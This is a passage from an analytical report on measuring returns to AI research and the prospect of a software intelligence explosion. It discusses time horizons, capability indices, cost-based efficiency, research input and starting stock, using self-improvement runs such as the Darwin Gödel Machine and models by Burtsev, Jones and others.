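Time horizons are even less closely tied to research output. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require records of how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

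Time horizon estimates are also imprecise, which is a problem for a short experiment. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of three and a half doublings. Comparisons between two systems are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, but a few tasks can still change the result a lot. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research engineering problems. That difference is nearly three-quarters of a doubling, which may be larger than the gain some self-improvement runs are meant to detect.

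METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that by February 2026 the strongest models had nearly exhausted even the enlarged collection of tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A time horizon measured on coding tasks, however long, does not show how well models do this part of research.

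The horizon also measures capability but not efficiency, because a success counts the same whether it costs ten cents or a hundred dollars. METR tests most models with the same scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so its historical trend mainly reflects better models. A run that keeps the model and rewrites the scaffold changes what METR usually holds constant.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

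Like the models that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The ECI doesn't use data on how long tasks take people, so it can combine many benchmarks into one score, but Nguyen and Fithian note that this score is harder to interpret.

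Abilities estimated this way have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling all of these values while halving the steepness of the curve. An ECI score is therefore like a temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Differences between scores can be compared with each other, but ratios of scores are meaningless.

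Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI so that they have a quantity that can double. Each additional ECI point multiplies capability by 2.72. Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute is associated with a 6.5% increase in capability on this definition. The 6.5% figure depends on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch AI had made its points half as large, the figure would be 13%, and the same improvement would count as twice as many doublings.

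Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking how much one ECI point adds to research effort. Halving the size of a point halves that number but doubles the number of points gained per doubling of training efficiency, so the product of the two numbers stays the same. They assume that each doubling of research effort doubles training efficiency. Under that assumption, growth accelerates if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

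For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be growing, so the calculation is of little use for predicting the next few years.

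The result of a self-improvement run can be expressed in doublings of training compute. Each doubling adds about 4.5 points, so an agent that gained 9 points would have gained as much as two doublings typically provide. Unlike doublings of e^ECI, this number doesn't depend on the size of a point. Reporting it would require testing the first and last agents on several benchmarks from the index. The conversion also assumes that a better scaffold raises scores across those benchmarks as a better-trained model does, and a scaffold tuned to one kind of coding problem may not.

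ECI scores also don't measure how much real work an AI can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### The cost of a fixed score

A third unit is the amount of money or compute an agent needs to reach a fixed score. Money and compute both have a true zero. Halving the amount needed is exactly one doubling of efficiency, because the same budget then covers twice as much work. This measure requires no assumption about the spacing of scores.

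The efficiency estimate that Tadepalli weighted most heavily is of this kind and is based on graduate-level science questions. It comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, and its 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.8 doublings a year. An experiment could produce a much better estimate, since its organisers can log the cost of each attempt.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that applied the same approach to human time. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up, or 0.86 doublings, and it would be the same however the script was scored. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train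 a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, also measures progress this way.

To report this unit, experimenters would have to record more than each agent's score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's repeated attempts at each problem, for example, may have raised its score partly by using more compute per task. Experimenters would need to test the first and last agents at several spending limits, plot score against cost for both, and measure how much less it costs to reach a given score with the last agent. They would also have to use the same prices throughout, since a discount from the model's provider is not a software improvement.

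The measured improvement may depend on the benchmark score chosen for the comparison. A better editing tool might halve the budget an agent needs to solve easy problems but not help with hard ones. At high scores the comparison may be impossible, because the original agent might not reach a score such as 50% on any budget.

### Burtsev's measure and tasks with no earlier cost

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, extends the cost measure from a single score to a fixed set of tasks. For each task q, let c₀(q) be the lowest cost of completing it at the start and c(q) the lowest cost now. His measure, written here as a sum with weights w(q) that add up to 1, is

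x = Σ w(q) ln(c₀(q)/c(q))

x is the weighted average, across tasks, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each task's cost has fallen. The tasks, their weights, the prices and the allowed error stay fixed. Dividing x by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it to doublings. If one of two equally weighted tasks now costs a quarter as much and the other costs the same, the average is one doubling.

The quantity x, which Burtsev calls capability, measures efficiency in the Jones model's sense because it compares the cost of doing the same tasks. If A is efficiency on these tasks, x is the logarithm of A, so the rate at which x rises is the growth rate of A. Burtsev's condition for self-amplifying progress compares how strongly a gain in x raises later research productivity with how quickly it makes further progress harder. When AI does all the research in the Jones model, the first quantity is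 λ and the second is β, so their ratio is r.

Burtsev describes x as a "local coordinate" for research capability, not a universal scale of intelligence. The coordinate stops working in cases like the following hypothetical one. An agent solves five of ten benchmark tasks for $8 each and never solves the other five. After a self-improvement run, the new agent solves the same five for $2 each and three of the others for $10 each.

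On the original five tasks, the cost has fallen to a quarter, which is two doublings of efficiency. The old agent did not solve the three new tasks at any budget, so c₀ and x are both infinite for them. The experimenters could substitute the price of having a person do the work, but then the result would depend on human wages. At $100 a task, the average over all eight solved tasks is 2.5 doublings, and at $1,000 it is 3.7, with no change in either agent. More attempts might help if the old agent could solve a task once in a hundred tries, since its cost would then be high but finite. If it can't solve the task at all, more attempts only raise the lower bound on c₀.

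The benchmark score in this example rises from 50% to 80%. All 30 points come from the three new tasks, and the fourfold saving on the other five doesn't affect the score.

Of the two gains, only the saving could enter an estimate of r when A stands for efficiency, or an estimate of the efficiency returns in Tadepalli's two-part condition. The three new tasks bear on his capability returns only if they represent work that AI research requires and someone has estimated how much of that work they account for. Human completion times for these tasks would help, because Tadepalli's conversion starts from the time horizon. Adding the new tasks to the two doublings of efficiency would require a way to value newly possible work relative to cheaper work, which cannot be derived from the two agents' costs.

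## Measuring input: what counts as research effort

The choice of output unit changes an estimate of r from the Darwin Gödel Machine run by a factor of about three, and the way input is counted can change it far more. Historical studies mostly count researchers, and sometimes add the compute they use. In a self-improvement run, no human does research once the program has started. The records instead show effort as attempts, model calls, tests and dollars, which don't all grow at the same rate.

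### What a run consumes

The SWE-bench run used five main kinds of input, and most have a rough equivalent in models of AI takeoff.

| Input | Amount | Closest equivalent in takeoff models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts to change an agent | 80 | None |
| Model calls to diagnose failures and edit code | Smaller part of the $22,000 bill | AI labour |
| Benchmark tests | Larger part of the bill | Compute for experiments |
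| Calendar time | About two weeks | Time (t in the Jones model) |
| Human design work | Outside the bill | Human researchers |

The run spent more on testing changes than on devising them, according to a rough estimate from figures that Zhang and colleagues give. Of the 80 new agents, 41 could still edit code. Testing these on 60 tasks each cost about $350 per agent, or roughly $14,000 in total, not counting the longer tests of the best agents.

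Attempts are easy to count but vary in size. The two comparison runs, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, each produced 80 agents, as the main run did, but cost only about $10,000 apiece. All three runs therefore used the same input measured in attempts, but the main run used 1.1 doublings more measured in dollars. More of its agents reached the full test (41 against 26), and the better agents tended to cost more to run.

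Dollars are also a flawed measure of research effort, because the price of a test depends on the model and the benchmark. Sixty Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5, while 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 70 times as much. Zhang and colleagues have released the models' output logs, so anyone could count output tokens (the units of text a model produces) instead, but a token from o1 doesn't represent the same amount of research as a token from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

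The human work is the hardest to count. People wrote the starting agent, the rules of the archive and the instructions for o1, which include advice such as avoiding endless loops and keeping tools general enough for any project. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet after preliminary tests, and set the 40% threshold for longer tests after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs. The $22,000 cost of a single run includes none of this work.

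### Weighting the inputs by spending

The Jones model needs a single number for R. Cunningham and colleagues get one by combining human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into an index, in which each input counts in proportion to what the company spends on it:

growth rate of R = sum over inputs of (share of spending × growth rate of the input)

Suppose a company spends 50% of its research budget on experiments, 40% on staff and 10% on AI labour. R doubles if all three double, but rises by only about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1) if AI labour alone doubles. Tadepalli uses a simpler measure, the growth of staff alone, which is equivalent to giving staff a weight of 100%. Even so, the growth of research input was the second-largest source of uncertainty in his results, after the growth of efficiency.

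Spending serves as the weight because companies want to get the most research for their money. If an extra dollar spent on experiments produced more progress than an extra dollar spent on staff, a company would gain by moving money from staff to experiments. When no such move helps, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, its spending reflects what its managers believe, which Cunningham and colleagues still consider informative.

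This reasoning mostly fails for a self-improvement run. Zhang and colleagues fixed the main test sizes and the models in advance, rather than adjusting the mix of tests and model calls until an extra dollar was equally useful on either. They used o3-mini for Polyglot partly to avoid Claude's rate limits. Some of the most valuable inputs, such as the benchmark, the open-source software and the published research on agents, were free, so weighting by spending would give them no weight.

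Even at companies, fixed weights work badly when the mix changes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If AI labour rose from 0.1% to 10% of a company's research spending while the total stayed the same, it would have grown by 6.6 doublings. Weighting this growth by the starting share would add 0.007 of a doubling to R, weighting it by the final share would add 0.66, and updating the weight continuously would add about 0.14. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on AI labour's actual share of spending, so they assumed that it was still low and that R was tripling each year.

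Spending figures also need to be adjusted for changes in price. If a provider halves the price of its model, the same $22,000 buys twice as many calls, but measuring effort in dollars would show no increase. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending.

### What a fixed mix can't reveal

Weights describe small changes around the current mix. A software intelligence explosion would be a very large change, with AI labour growing enormously while compute stayed fixed, so its course depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Whitfill and Wu estimate this elasticity, σ, from the way companies react to prices:

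ln(compute / labour) = σ × ln(price of labour / price of compute) + constant

Estimating σ therefore means finding the slope of a line, which requires at least two points with different relative prices. A self-improvement run with constant prices and a constant mix gives only one point, which fits any slope.

Experimenters could instead change the mix of labour and compute, for example by generating more proposals without running more tests. A small change would not help them much in estimating σ. If labour and compute start with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises R by 33% when σ is 0.5, by 41% when σ is 1 and by 46% when σ is 2. Noise in benchmark scores would easily hide these differences. Multiplying labour by a hundred raises R by factors of about 2, 10 and 30, which would be much easier to distinguish. A σ only slightly below 1 gives noticeably different results from a σ of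 1 mainly at such extremes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value equivalent to 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

### The starting stock

A much larger difficulty is estimating how much research came before the run. Historical estimates can often avoid this. When the research staff grows at a steady rate for long enough, the total amount of research ever done grows at the same rate, so a doubling of staff can stand in for a doubling of the total. In a run, each iteration uses roughly the same effort as the last, so the growth rate of effort is about zero, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by it gives no usable estimate.

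The alternative is to count total effort, as in the solution to the Jones equation that Erdil and colleagues derive. If λ is 1 and the equation has held since A was close to zero, then

A at the end / A at the start = (1 + E/S)^r

where E is the effort spent during the run and S is the starting stock, the research effort already spent on the system before the experiment began. The number of doublings of input is therefore log₂(1 + E/S), and it depends on S as much as on anything that happens in the run.

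Researchers often plot a run's scores against iterations, as if no research had come before the run. Input then grows from 1 at the first iteration to 80 at the last, which is 6.3 doublings. This figure depends on starting the count at iteration one, since starting at zero would make the number of doublings infinite. If earlier work on the scaffold took ten times as much effort as the run, or the equivalent of 800 iterations, the run raises total input from 800 to 880, which is only 0.14 of a doubling.

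Dividing the three possible counts of output by these two counts of input gives six values of r for the same run:

| Measure of output | Doublings of output | r with no earlier work (6.3 doublings of input) | r with earlier work ten times the run (0.14 doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate, 80% to 50% | 0.68 | 0.11 | 4.9 |
| Solve rate, 20% to 50% | 1.32 | 0.21 | 9.6 |
| Odds of success, 0.25 to 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 14.5 |

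Every value in the third column is far below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, and every value in the fourth is far above it. The choice of output measure changes r by a factor of 3, and the choice of starting stock changes it by a factor of 46.

On all three measures, r exceeds 1 if the starting stock of earlier work is more than 1.7 times the effort in the run. At the run's cost, this is about $37,000, much less than a year's pay for an engineer. The earlier work and the starting score have to belong to the same system, so the far larger sum people have put into coding agents in general doesn't show that r is above 1.

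### What belongs in the stock

The run's simple starting agent used little of what people already knew about building scaffolds, and a capable programmer could probably have written it quickly. If the stock S includes only the work that went into this agent, it may be quite small. The preliminary runs also count to the extent that their lessons shaped the agent or the search.

It is harder to decide whether S should include the research behind the field's published ideas. Developers had already built agents that edit single passages of a file or choose among several attempts at a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 may well have learned about such methods in training, so the run could have partly rediscovered known improvements. Counting the research behind those methods would make S many times larger. But the starting point would then have to be the best agent the field had already produced,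 and the run's final agent only equalled the best open-source agent whose results had been reproduced. Measured from that starting point, the gain in output is about zero, and so is r. The high values in the table come from combining a large stock of research with the score of an agent that used hardly any of it.

Including the language model's training in the input gives even stranger results. If a company had spent a hypothetical $22 million on the research behind the model, the run would increase the total by a thousandth, or 0.0014 of a doubling, and the solve rate would imply an r of over 900. Leaving the model out is not clearly right either, because the scaffold can't solve any tasks without it. An experimenter who wants to measure the returns to scaffold research can treat the model as fixed, but the result then applies only to scaffolds built around that model.

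Researchers making historical estimates also have to choose between narrow and broad counts of research. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field the narrower count often grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base. A run counted from its first iteration is an extreme case, because its base is a single attempt.

### Narrowing the range

The simplest improvement would be to record the earlier work in the same unit as the run. Experimenters could log the hours and compute spent on the starting agent, including failed versions and preliminary runs. They could also start from software with a documented history. Stockfish's developers publish how many tests they have run, so experimenters could add the tests of an agent that improved Stockfish to that total. The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar option, because people and agents can work on the same program and some of their costs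 are known.

The estimate of r is also less sensitive to errors in the starting stock when the run is long compared with that stock. If the stock is ten times the run, overestimating the stock by a factor of two nearly doubles r. If the run is ten times the stock, cumulative effort doubles about 3.5 times during the run, and the same mistake raises r by only about a third. The obvious way to get such a ratio without a very long run is to start with a very simple system, but early progress on a simple system may be a poor guide to research on an advanced one.

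The shape of the curve also gives some information about S. For the rise in the solve rate from 20% to 50%, the equation predicts a rate of about 43% after 40 iterations if there was no earlier work and r is 0.21, because most of the gains come early. With a stock of 800 iterations and an r of 9.6, it predicts about 32%. A test of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so telling these curves apart would require larger tests or repeated runs.

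A better test could rule out a very small stock of earlier research, but it could not distinguish a large stock from an even larger one. With 8,000 iterations of earlier work, the prediction at the halfway point is still about 32%, while r is 92. The curve also flattens for reasons unrelated to earlier research, such as when the model has already solved all the benchmark tasks it can. Records of the earlier work are therefore more useful than a precise fit to the curve.

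### More branches or more rounds

The calculations so far have assumed that λ is 1, which means that 80 attempts count the same whether agents make them one after another or all at once. The difference matters if parallel attempts duplicate each other. An agent in the tenth round can build on the previous nine, whereas agents working in parallel can't learn from each other until they finish.

In the Jones model, n rounds with k parallel branches contribute n × k^λ units of effective effort. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, sets λ for software research at 0.4. Applied to agent search purely as an example, this value makes 80 attempts worth very different amounts:

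- 80 rounds of one attempt: 80 units
- 40 rounds of two: 53 units
- 20 rounds of four: 35 units
- one round of 80: 6 units

Testing λ requires changing the number of branches while keeping the number of rounds and the starting agent the same. If four branches produce twice as many doublings of efficiency in the first few rounds as one branch, λ is about 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2. The comparison works best in early rounds, before the more productive search has used up more of the easy improvements.

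Running more successive rounds with a constant number of branches shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. This measures 1/β, but r is λ/β, so the result has to be multiplied by λ to estimate r. If λ were 0.4, the table's values based on the solve rate would fall from 0.21 and 9.6 to about 0.08 and 3.8.

The correction matters for takeoff because greater efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers at once, which adds branches. Faster AI researchers could instead complete more rounds in a month, provided their experiments also finished sooner.

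Takeoff models often rest on a guess about how r divides into λ and β. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 and an r of 1.25, with r based on the survey by Erdil and colleagues, so its β is 0.32. With these values, if AI did all the research with no other bottleneck, each doubling of efficiency would take about 5% less time than the last. With the same r and a λ of 1, it would take 13% less.

Most self-improvement runs don't vary branches or rounds in a way that could replace such guesses. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran two iterations at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot, but the two experiments also used different tasks and different models to solve them, so comparing them does not give an estimate of λ. The number of rounds is also unclear, because new agents could branch off from much earlier ones in the archive and about half of the attempts were dead ends. The final agent therefore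 has fewer than 80 generations of ancestors, and the other attempts worked partly like parallel branches, even when they ran at different times.

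## Time horizon: short runs, plateaus and model generations

The Darwin Gödel Machine made its 80 attempts in about two weeks. Takeoff forecasts apply r to years of research and many doublings of efficiency, so using an r estimated from such a run assumes that returns stay the same far outside the range the run covered. A short run is a poor test of that assumption, because curves that later diverge widely can look almost identical at first.

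### Three curves through the same points

Suppose a run doubles the total research effort on a system, earlier work included, and efficiency rises 2.5-fold, or 1.32 doublings. If λ is 1, r appears to be 1.32. At least three simple curves start and end at these values. With E for total effort as a multiple of its starting level, they are:

- a power law, A = E^1.32
- a logarithm, A = 1 + 1.5 log₂ E
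- a curve with a ceiling, A = 5 − 4E^(−0.68)

The Jones model predicts the power law, whose returns stay the same at every level of effort. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of effort adds 1.5 to efficiency, which is a shrinking percentage of current efficiency. The third curve approaches 5 but never reaches it. In the table, the returns at a given point are the elasticity of efficiency with respect to total effort.

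| | Power law | Logarithm | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency halfway through the run | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| Efficiency at the end of the run | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Returns at the end of the run | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Efficiency after three more doublings of effort | 39 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Returns after three more doublings | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Halfway through the run, the highest curve is only 15% above the lowest, a gap that a 60-task test could easily miss. By the end, however, returns are above 1 on the power law and below 1 on the other two curves, so the choice of curve determines whether the forecast is acceleration or slowdown.

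Real runs leave even more freedom. *From Search to Research* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading signals, suggests a ceiling curve with an extra unknown:

score = Q − C(b + b₀)^(−α)

Here b is the search budget, Q is the level the score approaches, and C and α set how quickly it gets there. The shift b₀ plays the same role as the starting stock. With four adjustable parameters, the formula can fit almost any short series that rises and then slows.

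Curves with and without a ceiling can even describe the same process. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived two approximations to how a language model's performance grows with compute during reinforcement learning. One is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the other is an S-shaped curve that levels off. Each holds over a limited range. When Cheng and colleagues used fitted curves to predict performance later in training, their accuracy varied with the training data and the kind of test.

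Several years of data can leave the same doubt. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had described the trend as exponential, but on the S-shaped curve the fastest growth was over by June 2025. Ge and colleagues concluded that data alone could not rule out either curve. The S-shaped curve fitted the past horizons more closely but forecast less accurately. METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was far above every horizon used in the fit.

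### Why a run levels off

Self-improvement runs often make most of their progress early. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading language models 24 hours per run to improve a small agent by rewriting its scaffold, retraining its model, or both. In runs that achieved any improvement, the first version submitted for testing typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. In runs with at least five versions, the search after the first version produced new records less than half as often in its second half as in its first.

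A flat stretch like this would suggest a low r if it came from research becoming less productive, but the benchmark's maximum score can also cause it. An agent that starts at 20% has only 80 points left to gain, so it can make at most eight 10-point gains, however good its research is. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove more generally that if every round improves a score that has a maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero.

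The fixed language model may also be a limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that each model has a maximum score that no scaffold can exceed. The CoEvoBench results show how much the model can limit a scaffold's score, though they don't prove that such a maximum exists. The untrained base model averaged 16.9% with the scaffolds the AI researchers wrote for it. When Xiao and colleagues put the instruction-tuned version of the same model into those scaffolds, the average rose to 33.9%, with gains on all five benchmarks, so neither the benchmarks nor the scaffolds had reached their limits. In the longest run, which tested 16 versions, only two late versions set new records. For both, the AI researcher had revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit it.

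Genuine diminishing returns are harder to isolate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had Claude Sonnet revise its solutions to 55 real software problems, and the average gain per round fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9. Part of the fall is an artefact, because solved problems add nothing to later averages and the unsolved ones are harder. The same researchers found that in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, each saved version tended to change less code than the one before. The pattern was much the same in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. People and machines may both edit software by making large changes and then small corrections, whatever the limits of the model.

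Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose separating these causes by keeping the model fixed and adding tools to the scaffold one at a time. At each step, experimenters would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count rises, the new tool has extended what the model can do. If the agent only solves the same tasks faster, the model's limit has probably not changed.

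Chance alone can also produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. If 80 agents all have a true solve rate of 40% and each takes a 60-task test, the best score so far will average about 47% after five agents, 52% after 20 and 55% after all 80. Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect in the Darwin Gödel Machine run by testing the best agents on more tasks. METR retests final versions for the same reason.

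Finally, an apparent plateau may be a pause between improvements. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) describes 100-iteration runs in which a language model improved programs that help solve planning problems. Most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. In all but one type of problem, however, the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later, and in two types at iterations 90 and 99. *EvoFlux* (2026), which evolves sequences of tool calls for small agents, reports a run that was still improving at its last generation.

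Repeating a run would show how much of the shape of its progress curve is due to chance. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) tested three methods of evolutionary search with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations each. On one task, the method that ranked last when each method was run once ranked first when each was judged by its best of 40 runs. Few self-improvement experiments can be repeated this many times. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another self-improving coding agent, cites computing cost and running time as limits on the number of independent runs.

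### The apple-picking model

An agent's early and late gains could give very different values of r, even without noise or a benchmark ceiling. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only those below a certain height. Each finds the apples within its reach at a rate proportional to the number left, so picking slows as fewer remain.

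Let s be the share of apples that the agent can reach. Let m be the money spent on searching and f the rate at which that money finds apples, with subscripts H for humans and A for agents. Then

share of apples left = s e^(−f_H m_H − f_A m_A) + (1 − s) e^(−f_H m_H)

The first term covers the easy improvements, which both people and agents find. The second covers the hard ones and does not include agent spending.

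Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples on an untouched tree, and each run finds 90% of the reachable apples that remain. The first run picks 36% of all the apples, the second 3.6% and the third 0.36%. The second run uses the same budget as the first but picks only a tenth as many apples. The agent can't reach the other 60%, however many runs it does. It can therefore beat a person on a small budget and still be unable to replace that person when the budget is large.

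Cunningham and Shetty connect this picture to the Jones model by defining the level of technology as

A = [ln(1 / share of apples left)]^(1/β)

People's returns stay constant at 1/β when λ is 1 and only people have worked on the problem. An agent's returns decline as it runs out of easy improvements.

An example shows how this affects a measurement. People have spent $1 million on a problem and picked 63% of the apples, and their returns are exactly 1. An agent then takes over. It can reach 40% of the tree, where it finds apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Efficiency starts at 1, and total spending counts as research effort.

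| Agent spending so far | Efficiency | r over the latest $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| $200,000 | 1.42 | 1.1 |
| $300,000 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| $400,000 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| $500,000 | 1.51 | 0.07 |

An estimate from the first stretch of the run would suggest an explosion, while one from the last would suggest that the problem is almost exhausted. Over the whole run, r is 1.0, which matches the human returns only because the run ended at $500,000. If it had continued to $1 million, r would have been 0.6. The high apples are still there, and people who return to the problem will remove the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the agent's stall is weak evidence about the returns to research in general.

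The result also depends on who did the earlier work. As METR notes, starting from software that other agents have already optimised is like starting partway along an agent's curve. An agent could get very different returns from two equally efficient programs with the same amount of research behind them if people had improved one and agents the other. The Jones model can't represent this difference because it describes the state of a technology with a single number, A.

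Cunningham and Shetty compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A stronger model can reach higher branches, so they expect a one-time jump with each model generation, followed by another stall. They also sketch a version in which agents work on AI itself, and each generation's reach depends on all the apples picked so far. Progress then sustains itself if the newly reachable branches are dense enough that each extra apple picked by one generation lets the next find more than one extra apple. A run with a fixed model may measure how quickly that model picks the apples within its reach, but not how many are just beyond it.

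The model simplifies a great deal. It treats discoveries as independent, although a deep idea from a person often creates new easy improvements for agents to find. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. In a self-improvement run, a new tool might let the agent make improvements it couldn't make before, even without a new model, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suspect. The curve could then rise again after a stall, and the early results would understate what the run could achieve.

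### Feedback that takes time

Moving from one model generation to the next also takes time, which Burtsev includes in his model. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI research, he defines it as

R_AI = χa/σ

The numerator of R_AI is the strength of the feedback. It consists of a, the proportional boost to research productivity that a small gain in AI capability could bring, and χ, the fraction of this boost that survives testing, integration and deployment. The denominator σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises, not the elasticity of substitution. Capability here is Burtsev's cost-based measure, the logarithm of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks. Small gains amplify themselves if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

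To find out how fast this happens, Burtsev follows a small lead ξ over the path that capability would otherwise have taken:

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

Here v is the speed at which capability is already rising, and τ is the delay before an improvement returns as greater research productivity. The lead makes further progress harder immediately, but it helps research only after the delay. When R_AI is close to 1, the lead grows at a rate of about

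vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσR_AI τ)

If R_AI is above 1, faster research raises this rate, but only towards a limit of ln(R_AI)/τ.

With R_AI = 1.2, vσ = 1 per year, and the half-year delay that Burtsev uses in his main scenarios, the lead grows by about 12.5% a year and doubles every five and a half years. Making research ten times as fast little more than doubles the growth rate, to about 29%. However fast research becomes, the growth rate cannot exceed 36%, at which the lead doubles every 1.9 years. Without the delay, the same tenfold increase in speed would double the lead every four months.

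The delay is much shorter when an agent edits its own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran two attempts at a time for two weeks. Each attempt took about eight hours, including tests, and the resulting agent could propose changes straight away. Burtsev's half-year development cycle is about 500 times as long, so for the same R_AI, the limit on how fast gains can amplify is about 500 times higher for scaffold edits.

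Ord calls the time a self-improvement loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. His examples range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold to months for better pretraining and decades for replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, because they involve only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. A two-week run can complete dozens of cycles of the scaffold loop, but not even one cycle of a loop that requires building a new model.

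### Fast progress without self-amplification

Burtsev's reproduction number can also change as research advances. In his finite-frontier model, the current approach to AI can take capability only as far as some limit X, and research gets harder on the way:

σ = β/(X − x)

where x is current capability and β sets how steeply difficulty rises. As x approaches X, σ grows without bound and R_AI falls towards zero, provided that the feedback stays finite. A new architecture or training method could raise X and start another period of amplification.

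In one of Burtsev's scenarios, X is 1, β is 2 and a is 3. The fraction χ starts at a half and rises as AI becomes more capable. R_AI starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability has covered 11% of the distance to the limit, peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again at 30%. An accurate experiment would therefore show self-amplification at 20% of the distance, but not at the start or at 40%. The brief period above 1 still matters, since AI reaches the halfway point after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. These parameter values are illustrative, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ for real AI research.

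Rapid progress alone does not show that R_AI is above 1. The speed v multiplies both terms of Burtsev's equation, so a company that hires more researchers or buys more compute can move faster without changing the balance between the terms. Feedback can also speed up progress even when it is too weak to amplify itself. In Burtsev's scenario with a = 0.5, R_AI never reaches 1, but AI covers 80% of the distance to the limit in 74 years instead of 96.

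Self-amplifying progress can also be slow. In the example with R_AI at 1.2, the lead doubles every five and a half years, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of research. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the feedback and the rising difficulty separately over successive development cycles, instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark curve.

Ord cautions that even precise estimates of returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the form of the whole curve. Returns could later strengthen or weaken enough to reverse the result. He still treats an elasticity above his threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall. Cunningham and colleagues likewise allow for growth spurts, in which acceleration begins and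 later stops. With a half-year delay per cycle, following just three development cycles would take 18 months.

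## Agent and human returns on a shared task: the NanoGPT speedrun

The returns to agents' research are easier to measure when the agents work on something other than themselves. The NanoGPT speedrun is well suited to this because people and agents have both tried to speed up the same public program, which trains a small language model. A faster program doesn't make any of them better at research, so the speedrun leaves out the feedback that could drive an intelligence explosion. But its results are training times on fixed hardware, which convert directly into doublings of efficiency.

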